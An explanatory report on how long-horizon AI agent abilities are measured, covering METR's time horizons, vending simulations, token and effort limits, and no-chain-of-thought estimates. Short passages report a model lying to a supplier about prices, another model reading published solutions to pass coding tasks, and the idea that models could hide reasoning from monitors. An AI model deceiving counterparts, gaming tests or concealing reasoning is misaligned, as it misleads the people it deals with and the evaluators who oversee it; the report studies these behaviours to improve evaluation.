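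ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra needed fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after models learned to finish the games. Models apparently either fail to understand a game or, once they do, play it about as efficiently as people. ARC Prize doesn't regard the result as proof of general intelligence, because the games are deterministic and have fixed goals, unlike much of the real world.

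### Several abilities in one score

ARC Prize says its games require exploration, building a model of the world, choosing goals, and planning and execution. A low score doesn't show which of these went wrong, and memory also affects the score. Astra played the games in two scaffolds. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

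| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The second column shows that Astra could explore and plan almost perfectly when it kept its earlier reasoning. The first column alone could give the wrong impression that it was poor at one or the other. GPT-6's 99.95% in the results table is presumably also a Provider Adapter score, since its best Standard score is 62.7%.

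Business simulations have the same problem, because a low balance may come from bad prices, forgotten orders or too little searching for suppliers. *AutoVend* (2026), another vending simulation, describes several remedies, including measures of partial progress, separate scores for different parts of the job, and methods that trace profits and losses to particular actions.

### Why five runs may not be enough

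Long runs are expensive. In September 2026, one simulated year of Vending-Bench 2 cost $104 in fees with GPT-6 Sol, $476 with Opus 5.5 and $810 with GPT-6 Astra. Andon Labs therefore runs each model only five or six times. Suppose two agents finish with these balances:

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | $12,000 | $11,000 | $10,000 | $9,000 | $3,000 | $9,000 |
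| Agent B | $11,500 | $8,000 | $7,000 | $6,000 | $2,500 | $7,000 |

Agent B could easily be the better agent, even though Agent A leads by $2,000, or 29%, and would look clearly better on a leaderboard. Each agent's runs have a standard deviation of about $3,400, so the 95% confidence interval for the difference is roughly −$3,000 to +$7,000. With this much spread, an evaluator would need about 45 runs of each agent to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of $2,000. At Astra's price, those runs would cost about $36,000 per agent.

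Five runs are also too few to detect rare collapses. An agent that collapses in 20% of runs has a 33% chance of getting through five runs without a collapse.

On the September leaderboard, GPT-6 Astra scored $15,515 ± $1,074, Opus 5 $11,182 ± $2,094 and Opus 4.7 $10,937 ± $1,181. The two Claude models are too close to rank. Astra's lead over Opus 5 is convincing if the ± is the standard deviation of the runs, but if the ± is the standard error of the mean, five runs are too few to be sure of the order.

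The spread is large partly because early luck compounds. If a business grows by 2% a day, an agent that loses $150 of its first $500 to a dishonest supplier will be about $890 behind by day 90, compared with an identical agent that happened to email a different supplier. Growth in an actual simulation is less regular because one machine can sell only so much, but the starting money still matters. In the original Vending-Bench, GPT-4o mini sold far fewer units when it began with $100 instead of $500, while beginning with $2,500 helped only slightly.

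### Exploiting the simulator

An agent can also profit from differences between the simulator and the real world. Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda when it told a competing supplier that it paid $1.00, and that supplier matched the invented price. A real wholesaler might check such a claim, or refuse to deal with a customer who had lied before. Unless the designer builds in such responses, lying is an easy way to raise the score. However, GPT-6 Astra earned much more than Opus 5.5 without ever lying, according to Andon Labs.

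Models may also come to recognise published tests. Claude Fable 5.2 recognised Vending-Bench 2 and recalled from the paper how the simulator calculates sales, but this doesn't seem to have helped. According to 新智元, it suspected that customer complaints and supplier failures were part of the test, placed only orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices, and paid 40% more for the same goods. Andon Labs attributes only part of its poor result to this caution.

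Testing agents with real customers removes some of these problems. In December 2026, Andon Labs published a test in which Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each ran five real online businesses. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, reports that each business started with $1,000 and that all 15 lost money. An agent that spent none of its $1,000 would presumably have ranked first. Astra lost the least, $89 on average, but sold nothing. According to Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, Claude's businesses made 11 sales and lost an average of $203, while Gemini's made one sale and lost an average of $256.

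## Measuring task length by human working time

An agent's bank balance in a vending simulation and its score on a puzzle have no common unit, so they can't be compared. METR's time horizon puts very different tasks on one scale, the time a skilled person needs to complete them. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which announced the method, gives a reason for measuring length: agents often seem to have more trouble stringing actions together than with the skills each step requires.

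Human time also predicted models' success well. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the measure, found that the logarithm of human time explained about 80% of the variation in success rates averaged over all models.

### Choosing the tasks

The original suite had 170 tasks, nearly all from three collections.

| Collection | Tasks | Time a person needs | Content |
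|---|---|---|---|
| SWAA | 66 | 1 to 30 seconds | Single decisions, code completion, arithmetic |
| HCAST | 97 | 1 minute to 30 hours | Software, machine learning, cybersecurity, general reasoning |
| RE-Bench | 7 | 8 hours each | Open-ended machine-learning research |

In one three-second task, the solver picks the shell script from a list of four file names. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes. Writing a program to convert data from one format to another, after working out the rules from examples, takes 56 minutes. In an eight-hour task, the solver uses a graphics processor to make a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster. METR wrote the SWAA tasks so it could also measure early models such as GPT-2, whose horizon was two seconds.

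All the tasks are self-contained. The solver receives instructions, usually a sentence to a few paragraphs long, and often some starting files. A program scores the result. Self-contained tasks make the comparison between people and agents fair, but they also require much less background knowledge than a typical job within a real project. At least one person completed each task in the original suite to confirm that it was possible.

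Kwa and colleagues also avoided choosing tasks because models failed them. Many makers of hard tests do choose tasks this way, which makes models look worse than people of similar ability. For the SWAA tasks, Kwa and colleagues wrote a first set of 71 without running any model on them, then dropped the few that more than one person had failed.

### Timing people

The human baseline for the original suite consists of more than 800 timed attempts totaling 2,529 hours. For HCAST and RE-Bench, METR hired professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity with an average of about five years' experience. They worked in the same environment as the agents while METR recorded their screens and audio. On HCAST tasks, they earned bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than others.

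METR timed the other two collections differently. Its usual set-up adds seconds or tens of seconds to every attempt, which is too much when timing a two-second task. For SWAA, its own employees therefore did the tasks in a web application that timed only how long they took to read and answer the question. On RE-Bench, people had eight hours to get the best score they could. These tasks are therefore defined as eight hours long, and a model succeeds if it matches the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours.

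Several people attempt most tasks, typically about four according to Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, a reanalysis of METR's data by two statisticians. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which is the nth root of the product of n times. If three people succeed in 30, 60 and 240 minutes, the ordinary mean is 110 minutes, but the geometric mean is

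(30 × 60 × 240)^(1/3) ≈ 76 minutes

Kwa and colleagues average people's completion times using the geometric mean, so one slow person affects the result less than with the ordinary mean. They chose it because completion times are roughly symmetric around the middle on a logarithmic scale, and because it predicts the models' success better than the ordinary mean does.

Leaving out the failures is more debatable. On the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, only 286 of 558 attempts succeeded. Many people apparently failed for reasons that don't apply to models, such as boredom, interruptions or a lack of the right expertise. The pay scheme also encouraged people to guess quickly or give up and move on to tasks where they expected to earn more. But if a task is so long that only the fastest people finish it, the average of the successful times will be too short. This makes models' horizons look shorter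 than they are, and the problem is worst on the longest tasks, where often fewer than half of the attempts succeed. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis published under a pseudonym, estimates that accounting for failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28–47%.

Kwa and colleagues also calculated a time horizon for the people, using the same method as for models. The result was about one and a half hours, even though METR paid for up to eight hours per task. They consider this result artificially low because people had an incentive to give up early. A two-hour horizon therefore does not show that a model has overtaken human professionals.

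The result also depends on how well the people being timed know the project. METR compared its contractors with the maintainers of one of its own code repositories on a handful of real issues, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. One bug took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor 81. Another issue took a maintainer 20 minutes and a contractor 113, and the contractor's work still needed changes. Models succeeded on these issues about as often as the contractors' times would predict, but less often than the maintainers' times would predict. A two-hour task in METR's suite is therefore best understood as two hours' work for a new hire or a freelancer. Someone who knows the code might finish similar work in 10 or 20 minutes.

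Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 attempts by contractors and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, they spent 25% to 75% of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Differences in completion time between short tasks may therefore reflect the length of the instructions as much as the difficulty of the work.

### Running the models

To evaluate a new model, METR first tries it on a small development set of tasks, chooses a suitable scaffold and fixes faults unrelated to the model's ability. It then runs the resulting agent six times (eight in the original paper) on each task in the main suite, up to a limit on tokens and time. METR converts continuous scores to success or failure using a threshold based on human performance. People review any run that may involve cheating. The runs could in theory finish in about a day, but the process usually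 takes at least one to two weeks because software breaks and tasks need repairs.

METR then fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from how long a task takes humans. The curve falls as tasks get longer, and the time horizon is the task length at which it crosses 50%. METR also reports an 80% horizon, which was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon in the original results.

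### What a two-hour horizon means

A time horizon measures task length by how long the work takes a human, not by how long the model runs. A model with a two-hour horizon will fail many tasks that take a human two hours.

METR first estimated GPT-5's time horizon at about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

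This is very different from a 50% chance on each task. If every task were a coin flip, six runs on the same task would all have the same outcome only about 3% of the time, but GPT-5's runs did so on about two-thirds of the tasks. The difference also matters to users, because six independent coin flips would produce at least one success 98% of the time, while GPT-5 would still fail on a third of the tasks after six tries. Someone who knew which tasks belonged to the reliable third could hand those over without much worry, but the horizon alone doesn't identify them.

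A model can also complete some jobs far longer than its measured horizon. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, points to agents that wrote a web browser and a C compiler, each of which would take a person weeks or months. The results were imperfect, but better than the agents' measured horizons would suggest. Cotra, who works at METR, thinks that in early 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about 12 hours, agents already had horizons of more than a hundred hours on very precisely specified software tasks like these.

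### From two seconds to twelve hours

Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of the leading models released between 2019 and early 2025 doubled about every seven months (207 days, 95% confidence interval 166 to 240). The 80% horizon was shorter but doubled at almost the same rate, every 204 days.

The growth came partly from models getting better at recovering from mistakes. The researchers read 31 failed runs by a GPT-4 model and 32 by the later o1. Twelve of the GPT-4 failures involved repeatedly trying an action that didn't work, compared with 2 of the o1 failures. But o1 gave up too early in 16 runs, compared with 8 for GPT-4. The two sets of failures aren't strictly comparable, because o1 solved many of the easier tasks and so its failures came from harder ones.

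In January 2026, METR replaced the original suite with a larger one, described in *Time Horizon 1.1*. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53 others, bringing the total to 228. It made most of the removals and changes because tasks had confusing instructions, had faulty scoring or were easy to cheat on. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR also re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models.

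| Model | Original suite | Suite 1.1 | Confidence interval, suite 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes | 32–106 minutes |
| o3 | 1.6 hours | 2.0 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 2.3 hours | 3.6 hours | 2.0–8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.8 hours | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12.2 hours |

GPT-5's time horizon rose by 55% when it was measured on the new task suite, although the model hadn't changed. METR attributes such shifts mainly to the different mix of tasks and to chance, and only to a small extent to new software for running the tasks. Older models' horizons fell while newer models' rose, which made growth look faster. For models since 2023, the doubling time was 165 days with the original suite and 131 days with the new one. A time horizon therefore depends on the tasks as well as the model,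 and a difference between figures from different suites can reflect a change in the tasks rather than progress.

Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February with a horizon of about 12 hours, more than double that of Opus 4.5, which came out two and a half months earlier. Cotra doesn't take the 12 hours literally, because the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The results on individual tasks are easier to interpret. Of the 19 software engineering tasks estimated to take a person more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least once and four reliably.

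### How the 1.1 suite became saturated

To find the task length at which an agent's success rate falls to 50%, METR needs tasks both shorter and longer than that. If an agent solves most of the longest tasks at least some of the time, there are few failures from which to locate the 50% point, and a handful of results can change the estimate substantially. The new suite came out at the end of January, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already describes it as nearly saturated.

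When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results on 8 May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite. A figure above that level is better read as "probably more than 16 hours" than as an estimate that can rank strong models. METR had not published horizons for some other recent models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, though it says it lacks the capacity to cover every release.

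A month later, METR didn't try to calculate a horizon for Claude Mythos 5. According to its summary of pre-release tests (METR, 2026), it ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks to find an upper limit to the model's abilities quickly, but couldn't find one. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model METR had previously evaluated had solved, although it occasionally misread subtle instructions. METR concluded that it would need more hard tasks to establish a limit by testing alone. It still judged the model to be roughly on trend, based partly on information from Anthropic, the model's developer.

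### The November 2026 update

METR published its next set of results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The full title includes the claim that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update adds tasks that would take people much longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review. The lengths of these added tasks are estimates. The update also includes more open-ended tasks that require judgment, on which models did worse than on coding.

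The leading models now have horizons of about a working week. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, names GPT-6 Astra among the models that can finish tasks this long and gives a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months. At that rate, horizons grow about tenfold in a year, compared with about 3.3-fold at the original paper's seven-month doubling time.

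If o3's two-hour horizon in April 2025 had doubled every seven months, the leading models would have reached about 11 hours by September 2026, when GPT-6 was new. A 40-hour working week is between three and four times as long. The newer rate, doubling every 3.6 months, comes closer to 40 hours, since it takes Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February 2026 to about 46 hours by September. This agreement is encouraging, but it could be partly luck because Opus 4.6's estimate has a wide confidence interval.

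The 3.6-month figure isn't good evidence that progress sped up during 2026. It equals about 110 days, which lies between the two doubling times METR had already calculated with the 1.1 suite: 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. The original paper reported a doubling time of seven months for 2019 to 2025, but both news articles say its plot showed four months, which is close to the later estimate for models since 2023. Readers who compare the new figure with the articles' four months would conclude that little had changed since March 2025, even though it is about half the doubling time in the original paper.

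Cotra's forecasts also give a sense of how surprising the new horizons are. In January 2026, her median forecast for the longest 50% horizon at year's end was 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed about 40 hours. After the Opus 4.6 result, she raised the forecast to more than 100 hours. A working week is at the upper end of the first forecast and well below the second. The comparison is rough because Cotra was forecasting performance on tasks like those in the 1.1 suite.

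### Why longer tasks are expensive

Adding longer tasks prevents saturation only until models catch up, and each extension takes more human work than the last. Suppose METR wanted human times for 30 new tasks of 40 hours each. With its usual four or so attempts per task, people would work for 4,800 hours, nearly twice the total for the original suite. If half the attempts failed, each task would have about two successful times to average. METR would also have to change its terms for the people it hires, since it had been paying them for at most eight hours per task.

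Longer tasks are more likely to have estimated times than measured human times. In the original suite, researchers estimated the lengths of 21 tasks from informal trial runs and from similar tasks that people had completed. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of tasks in suite 1.1 have an expert's estimate instead of a measured time. For tasks of eight hours or more, METR had measured human times for six of the 14 in the original suite, but for only five of the 31 in suite 1.1.

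Estimates of task length can be wrong in a consistent direction. Kwa and colleagues found a possible example when they applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems whose lengths engineers had estimated. Models' time horizons doubled around every 70 days on these problems, compared with every 143 days for models of the same period on METR's own tasks. The engineers had apparently underestimated how long a newcomer would need for the easiest problems. Such underestimates make weak models' horizons too short, which exaggerates the growth from weak models to strong ones.

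An error in the estimates for the longest tasks would mainly affect the strongest models. If those tasks take people half as long as METR estimates, a reported horizon of a working week might be closer to half a week. ErnestScribbler calculates that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between one person and another would change horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Measured times can also be biased. If METR gives its hardest tasks to its most capable people, those tasks will look shorter than they would be for the people who did the easy ones.

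A new suite also makes it harder to compare new models with old ones. METR re-estimated only 14 of 33 models on suite 1.1. Some of the others were no longer publicly available, and some would have needed major scaffold changes. For the period before 2023, METR had to join results from the new suite to those from the old one.

Cotra raises a more basic doubt about whether human hours still measure difficulty when a task takes weeks. METR counts only work that people can't trivially split up, but month-long software projects are fairly easy to divide, and teams nearly always have to divide projects that take years of work. If most very long projects consist of shorter tasks, agents that can reliably complete 80-hour tasks might handle projects of any size, with some agents assigning work to others.

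Cotra thinks dividing a long project into separate pieces probably won't work completely, because people on a project rely on a shared understanding that written plans don't fully capture. Dividing a six-month project so that nobody needs to understand the whole might take two months. A colleague of Cotra's has suggested measuring a task by the calendar time that a large team would need. A project that twenty people could finish in a week would then count as a week's work, while a mathematical problem that would take a year however many people worked on it would still count as a year's.

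## Setting the reasoning budget and the tools allowed

Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, gave Qwen3-8B the same 1,319 grade-school mathematics problems with different limits on the length of its answers. The model got 0.08% right with a limit of eight tokens per answer and 93.18% right with a limit of 1,024. The eight-token limit obviously explains the low score, but on long tasks an evaluator can more easily mistake the effect of a limit for a lack of ability, because evaluators rarely know in advance how many tokens a day's work needs. A model's long-horizon score can change a great deal with the test conditions.

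### What to fix and report

An evaluator who compares models should hold the following constant where possible, and publish them with the scores:

- the token limit for the whole attempt and for each model call, and whether it covers input as well as output
- the effort setting, which tells a model how much to reason, and which developers implement in different ways under the same names
- the number of attempts, how many answers the model may submit in each, and whether it learns that an answer was wrong
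- the handling of context, including when the scaffold summarises old messages and whether it keeps earlier reasoning
- the tools, installed software and network access
- the scaffold and the software that runs the model
- the cost of every call, including calls that only check answers or choose between them

Small details of the test setup can change a ranking. In *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on 100 programming problems, and it solved 93. When they added numpy, a common library missing from the test environment, the same answers scored 99. Without numpy, Opus had ranked behind GPT-OSS-120B, which scored 97 with two attempts per problem.

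Prices per token are also a poor guide to cost. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash costs about a sixteenth as much as Opus 5.5 per output token. When it wrote three answers to each mathematics problem and picked one, it solved 52 of 60 problems at an average cost of 17.6 cents per problem. Opus solved 57 with one attempt at each, at an average of 10.3 cents per problem.

### Running out of tokens or reasoning wrongly

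The first thing to check when a score is surprisingly low is the truncation rate, the share of answers that the token limit cuts off. Verma's results show how closely the truncation rate and the score can be correlated.

| Token limit | Answers cut off | Answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 100% | 2.3% |
| 256 | 59.2% | 51.6% |
| 512 | 3.0% | 92.0% |
| 1,024 | 0.2% | 93.2% |

Verma recommends raising the limit on a separate set of problems until few answers hit it and the score levels off. The report should then give the limit, the lengths of the answers, the share that reached the limit, and the stopping rules. If that share is low, truncation can't explain differences in scores. In *GTA* (2026), a study of problems about networks, the limit cut off only 1.2% of answers, too few to explain differences of 4 to 7 percentage points between versions of the system.

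Reasoning models need a much larger token budget. With reasoning switched on and a limit of 256 tokens, Qwen3-8B used every token on its chain of thought and never reached an answer. Cutting reasoning short can even be worse than skipping it. *Broken Chains* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V3.2, given half its usual tokens, scored 17% with a truncated chain of thought and 53% when it answered directly.

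A model can leave its reasoning unfinished without running out of tokens. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026) describes a fine-tuned version of Olmo-3-7B that did so on 78.9% of grade-school problems. It never reached the token limit, so a larger limit would not have helped.

For agents, the evaluator has to record why each run ended. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) let agents submit answers repeatedly, told them whether each was correct, and stopped a run if three answers in a row were essentially the same. On Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks in a computer terminal, 39% of the failed runs had used up their ten million tokens. On SWE-Bench Pro, where the tasks are changes to real software, only about 1% of the failed runs had used up their 30 million, and in the rest the agent was repeating itself. More tokens might have rescued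 some of the Terminal-Bench runs, but most of the SWE-Bench Pro runs needed a different approach.

Rerunning the failed tasks with a higher limit is a more direct check, but the evaluator should also rerun them at the old limit for comparison. If a model solves each task 40% of the time, it will solve about 40% of its failed tasks on a second try even if raising the limit makes no difference.

### When more reasoning helps

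A fixed token limit cuts off the longest tasks first, which shortens the measured time horizon. According to *More compute, more capability*, a summary from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), agents need thousands of tokens for tasks that take a person a minute, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. When AISI raised the limit on its cybersecurity tasks from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the 80% time horizon of the leading models rose from roughly 2 hours to 14. The trend over the past year's models also became about 60% steeper, because newer models made better use of the extra tokens.

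AISI found that on cybersecurity tasks, each doubling of the token limit adds about the same number of percentage points to the success rate, so each further gain takes twice as many extra tokens as the last.

Raising the limits has different effects in other subjects. McFadyen and colleagues raised the limits on five tests well above what evaluators usually allow and averaged the gains over six models.

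| Test | Usual limit (tokens) | Raised limit | Gain in score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Terminal-Bench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

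Tokens still matter on the two software tests, where the gains were small because the usual limits were already generous. AISI reports a gain of about 25% on these tests between one and ten million tokens. On HealthBench, by contrast, models gained almost nothing from 600 times as many tokens. AISI suggests that extra computation helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code. The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems.

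Effort settings have less predictable effects than token limits, because they change what a model does as well as how long it can run. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), higher effort did not improve accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons. The technical report *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) shows accuracy rising smoothly with effort on eight tests of mathematics, science, knowledge and code. In agent tasks, higher effort always produced longer runs but was only weakly related to accuracy.

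*What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) compared effort settings on eight recent models. Models usually solved more tasks at higher effort, but not with every increase. When GPT-5.6-sol went from "high" to "xhigh" on Terminal-Bench, it solved five new tasks but failed eight it had solved before, falling from 76 to 73 out of 89. Each task ran only once per setting, and in a check with four runs, such reversals were about as common as chance would produce. So the result is better evidence that extra effort had stopped helping than that it did harm.

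Higher reasoning effort cost more. On SWE-Bench Pro tasks that GPT-5.6-sol solved at every setting, the average cost rose from $0.27 at low effort to $1.24 at the highest, partly because runs grew from about 15 model calls to 28. But turning reasoning off didn't reliably save money. Without reasoning, GPT-5.6-luna needed 21.5 calls per task, compared with 5.4 at low effort, and cost more than four times as much.

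Models may score higher at higher reasoning effort partly because they look up the solution more often. GPT-5.6-sol read the published solution in the software's version history on 15.9% of SWE-Bench Pro tasks at low effort and 75.0% at the highest effort. When Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted network access, its success rate at the highest effort fell from 77.3% to 59.1%.

A flat result can also mean that the tasks are too easy. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 scored the same at all five effort settings on two software tasks, but the model already had full marks at the default setting.

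### When longer reasoning hurts, and what a long trace means

*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele et al., 2025) presents tasks on which longer reasoning lowers accuracy. In one, the model reads that it has an apple and an orange, along with irrelevant statements about probabilities, and must say how many fruits it has. Claude Opus 4 was nearly always right with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to 85–90% as its reasoning grew longer. In its reasoning traces, it returned repeatedly to the irrelevant numbers. These results come from 2025 models and deliberately misleading questions. The same models stayed accurate with longer reasoning on ordinary arithmetic tests.

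In one experiment, the researchers asked the model for more or less reasoning. In another, they had it answer each question five times and compared its shorter and longer answers. On logic puzzles, o3-mini did better when asked for more reasoning, but when it chose the length itself, its longer answers were less accurate than its shorter ones. The extra reasoning evidently didn't cause those errors. A model that is struggling with a question probably writes more and is also more likely to be wrong.

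A long trace is therefore weak evidence of a long horizon, because a horizon depends on whether the model finished tasks of a known length, not on how much it wrote. In *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026), the correlation between trace length and the time people took on the same visual puzzles was only 0.16 to 0.30. *Performative Thinking?* (2025) found that the link between trace length and difficulty disappeared on problems unlike those in training.

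Training can also shorten a trace without much loss of ability. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) reports that a small Qwen model averaged 62.4% on a set of tests with an 8,000-token limit, but only 31.9% when cut off at 2,048 tokens. Versions trained to be brief scored 61.0% and 62.3% with answers about as long as the truncated ones.

### One long attempt or many short ones

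An evaluator with ten million tokens can use them all on one attempt or divide them equally among ten. For long chains of dependent steps, one long attempt is often better. Suppose a model gets each step right 99% of the time on a 500-step task in which any error is fatal. An attempt with one million tokens succeeds 0.7% of the time, and at least one of ten such attempts succeeds 6% of the time. If the model could halve its error rate by using all ten million tokens on one attempt and checking its work, that attempt would succeed 8% of the time.

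*The Sequential Edge* (Sharma and Chopra, 2025) found that attempts which built on earlier ones beat a vote among independent attempts in 95.6% of comparisons at equal computation. *Let Me Think!* (2025) found that one long chain of thought used computation far more efficiently than many short ones for working out whether points in a network are connected, though only until the returns to length diminished. But *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) reports that many short answers without reasoning can outperform one full-length attempt on some tests.

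McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten runs that each had a tenth of the tokens. Using ten short runs raised success from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam, but only from 67% to 70% on SWE-Bench Pro. On FrontierMath, the three newest models did worse with ten short runs.

In those figures, a task counts as solved if any run solved it, which assumes that somebody can recognise the right answer. Voting selects the most common answer without checking whether it is right. If a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and the same wrong answer 40% of the time, at least one of ten attempts will be right 97% of the time, but the most common answer will usually be wrong.

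Yang and colleagues measured how often models fail to choose a correct answer from those they have generated. Qwen3-Next produced at least one correct answer to 38 of 60 mathematics problems, but chose a correct one for only 30. In programming, using the public examples to choose the better of two programs raised success by an average of 6.2 percentage points over a single attempt. Across five models, this method gained 31 problems and lost none. Asking the model to judge three programs lowered success by 8.6 points, mainly because it often failed to return a choice. Keeping the first program in those cases would have raised success by 3.6 points.

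Agents can't always discard a bad attempt, because their actions may already have changed files or sent messages. Yang and colleagues therefore had agents compare plans before acting, but this didn't improve results on average. When they had DeepSeek V4.1 Flash review its own progress every two steps, it completed 55 of 160 office-style workflows, down from 78.

### Time horizons without a chain of thought

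The strictest limit an evaluator can set on reasoning is to allow no chain of thought. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (Ward, Gould and Woodruff, 2026) reports how 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, performed without one on 43 benchmarks covering mathematics, coding, knowledge, tool use and some safety-related abilities. The researchers wanted to know how much a model could work out without leaving a trace for people or monitoring software to read.

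They estimated time horizons with METR's method. They took human completion times from existing data for some benchmarks and from small trials for others, and used Claude Opus 4.7 to estimate the rest. GPT-5.5 had a 50% time horizon of about three minutes. Time horizons have doubled about once a year since 2019 (every 373 days, 95% confidence interval 167 to 691). METR's estimates of the doubling time for software tasks, on which models may reason, range from about three to seven months.

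Ward and colleagues attribute the difference to the chain of thought, and argue that most gains since GPT-4 have come from written reasoning. This is plausible, since models without a chain of thought rarely solved a question that o3-mini couldn't solve with one. Models in the running-total task also could do only a few steps per turn without writing anything down.

But the contrast doesn't isolate the effect of the chain of thought, because the tasks and the sources of the human times also differ. METR's tasks are mostly software projects in which an agent uses tools over many turns, while the 43 benchmarks consist largely of questions. Even the difference in speed is uncertain, since the confidence interval is wide enough to include some of METR's doubling times. To isolate the effect, researchers would have to run the same models on the same tasks with reasoning on and off.

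The three-minute estimate probably understates what GPT-5.5 can do without visible reasoning. Forcing a reasoning model to answer immediately is unusual and may hurt its performance. A model could also, in principle, hide reasoning in text that looks innocent. On the other hand, some questions test recall, which needs little reasoning however long a person would take.

### Carrying exact state through 196 tool calls

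The running-total and no-reasoning tests both withhold tools. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) gave a model tools for all the arithmetic and tested whether it could keep track of the results. The task was to compute MD5, a standard procedure that turns a text into a 128-bit number called a digest. For a short text, this takes 64 rounds, and the state to track is four numbers of up to ten digits each.

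In every round, the model, gpt-oss-120b, called one tool to get the round's constants, another to combine three of the numbers and a third to produce a new number. It then had to reorder the four numbers and pass them to the next round. With setup and finishing, this took 196 dependent calls. The inputs were unfamiliar, so the model couldn't recall the digest from memory, and any uncorrected slip would almost certainly make the digest wrong.

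With one provider's service, 21 of the 34 runs that produced a digest were correct, or 62%. Another 71 runs produced no digest because they looped, stopped early or were development runs that the researchers abandoned. If all 71 count as failures, the success rate is 20%. By the formula for constant step accuracy, these two rates correspond to about 99.8% and 99.2% accuracy per call. The study shows that a fairly small model can carry exact state through 196 calls, but not that it does so reliably.

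Success depended on whether the software returned the model's earlier reasoning to it on each turn. This model writes its reasoning in a separate channel, which some providers' software removes, and runs failed when the channel was removed. When Pai and Xian moved the same text into the model's ordinary messages, it still failed, usually within the first 12 to 24 calls, presumably because its training had taught it to use earlier reasoning from the separate channel. Other models may differ, since the Qwen3 models kept a running total steadily even though the software deleted their earlier reasoning.

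Pai and Xian also replaced the arithmetic tools with a second copy of the model. The copy computed each operation three times and took the majority result, which removed most arithmetic errors. The main model still caused most failures by passing on the wrong numbers. In seven long runs, it skipped rounds 40 to 47. Runs in which the main model lost track of the state still failed even with every arithmetic result corrected.

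### Whether to allow tools

Some researchers object to tools because tools can hide the ability being tested. A model that writes a short program to add 2,000 numbers hasn't shown that it can keep a running total in its chain of thought. Sinha and colleagues point out that much reasoning is too fuzzy to turn into a tool, so a model has to carry out some steps itself. A test with tools could miss a weakness that appears only in those steps.

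Others regard tool use as part of any realistic ability, as Khan and colleagues did in their reply to the Apple puzzle experiments. People use software for long calculations, and agents normally can too. Banning tools may therefore cause failures that would never occur in real use.

The MD5 results are evidence that tools do not eliminate long-horizon errors. Even with perfect arithmetic tools, the model had 196 chances to pass on the wrong number or call the wrong tool. Tool use can itself be a long task, so a test that allows tools may still measure sustained execution.

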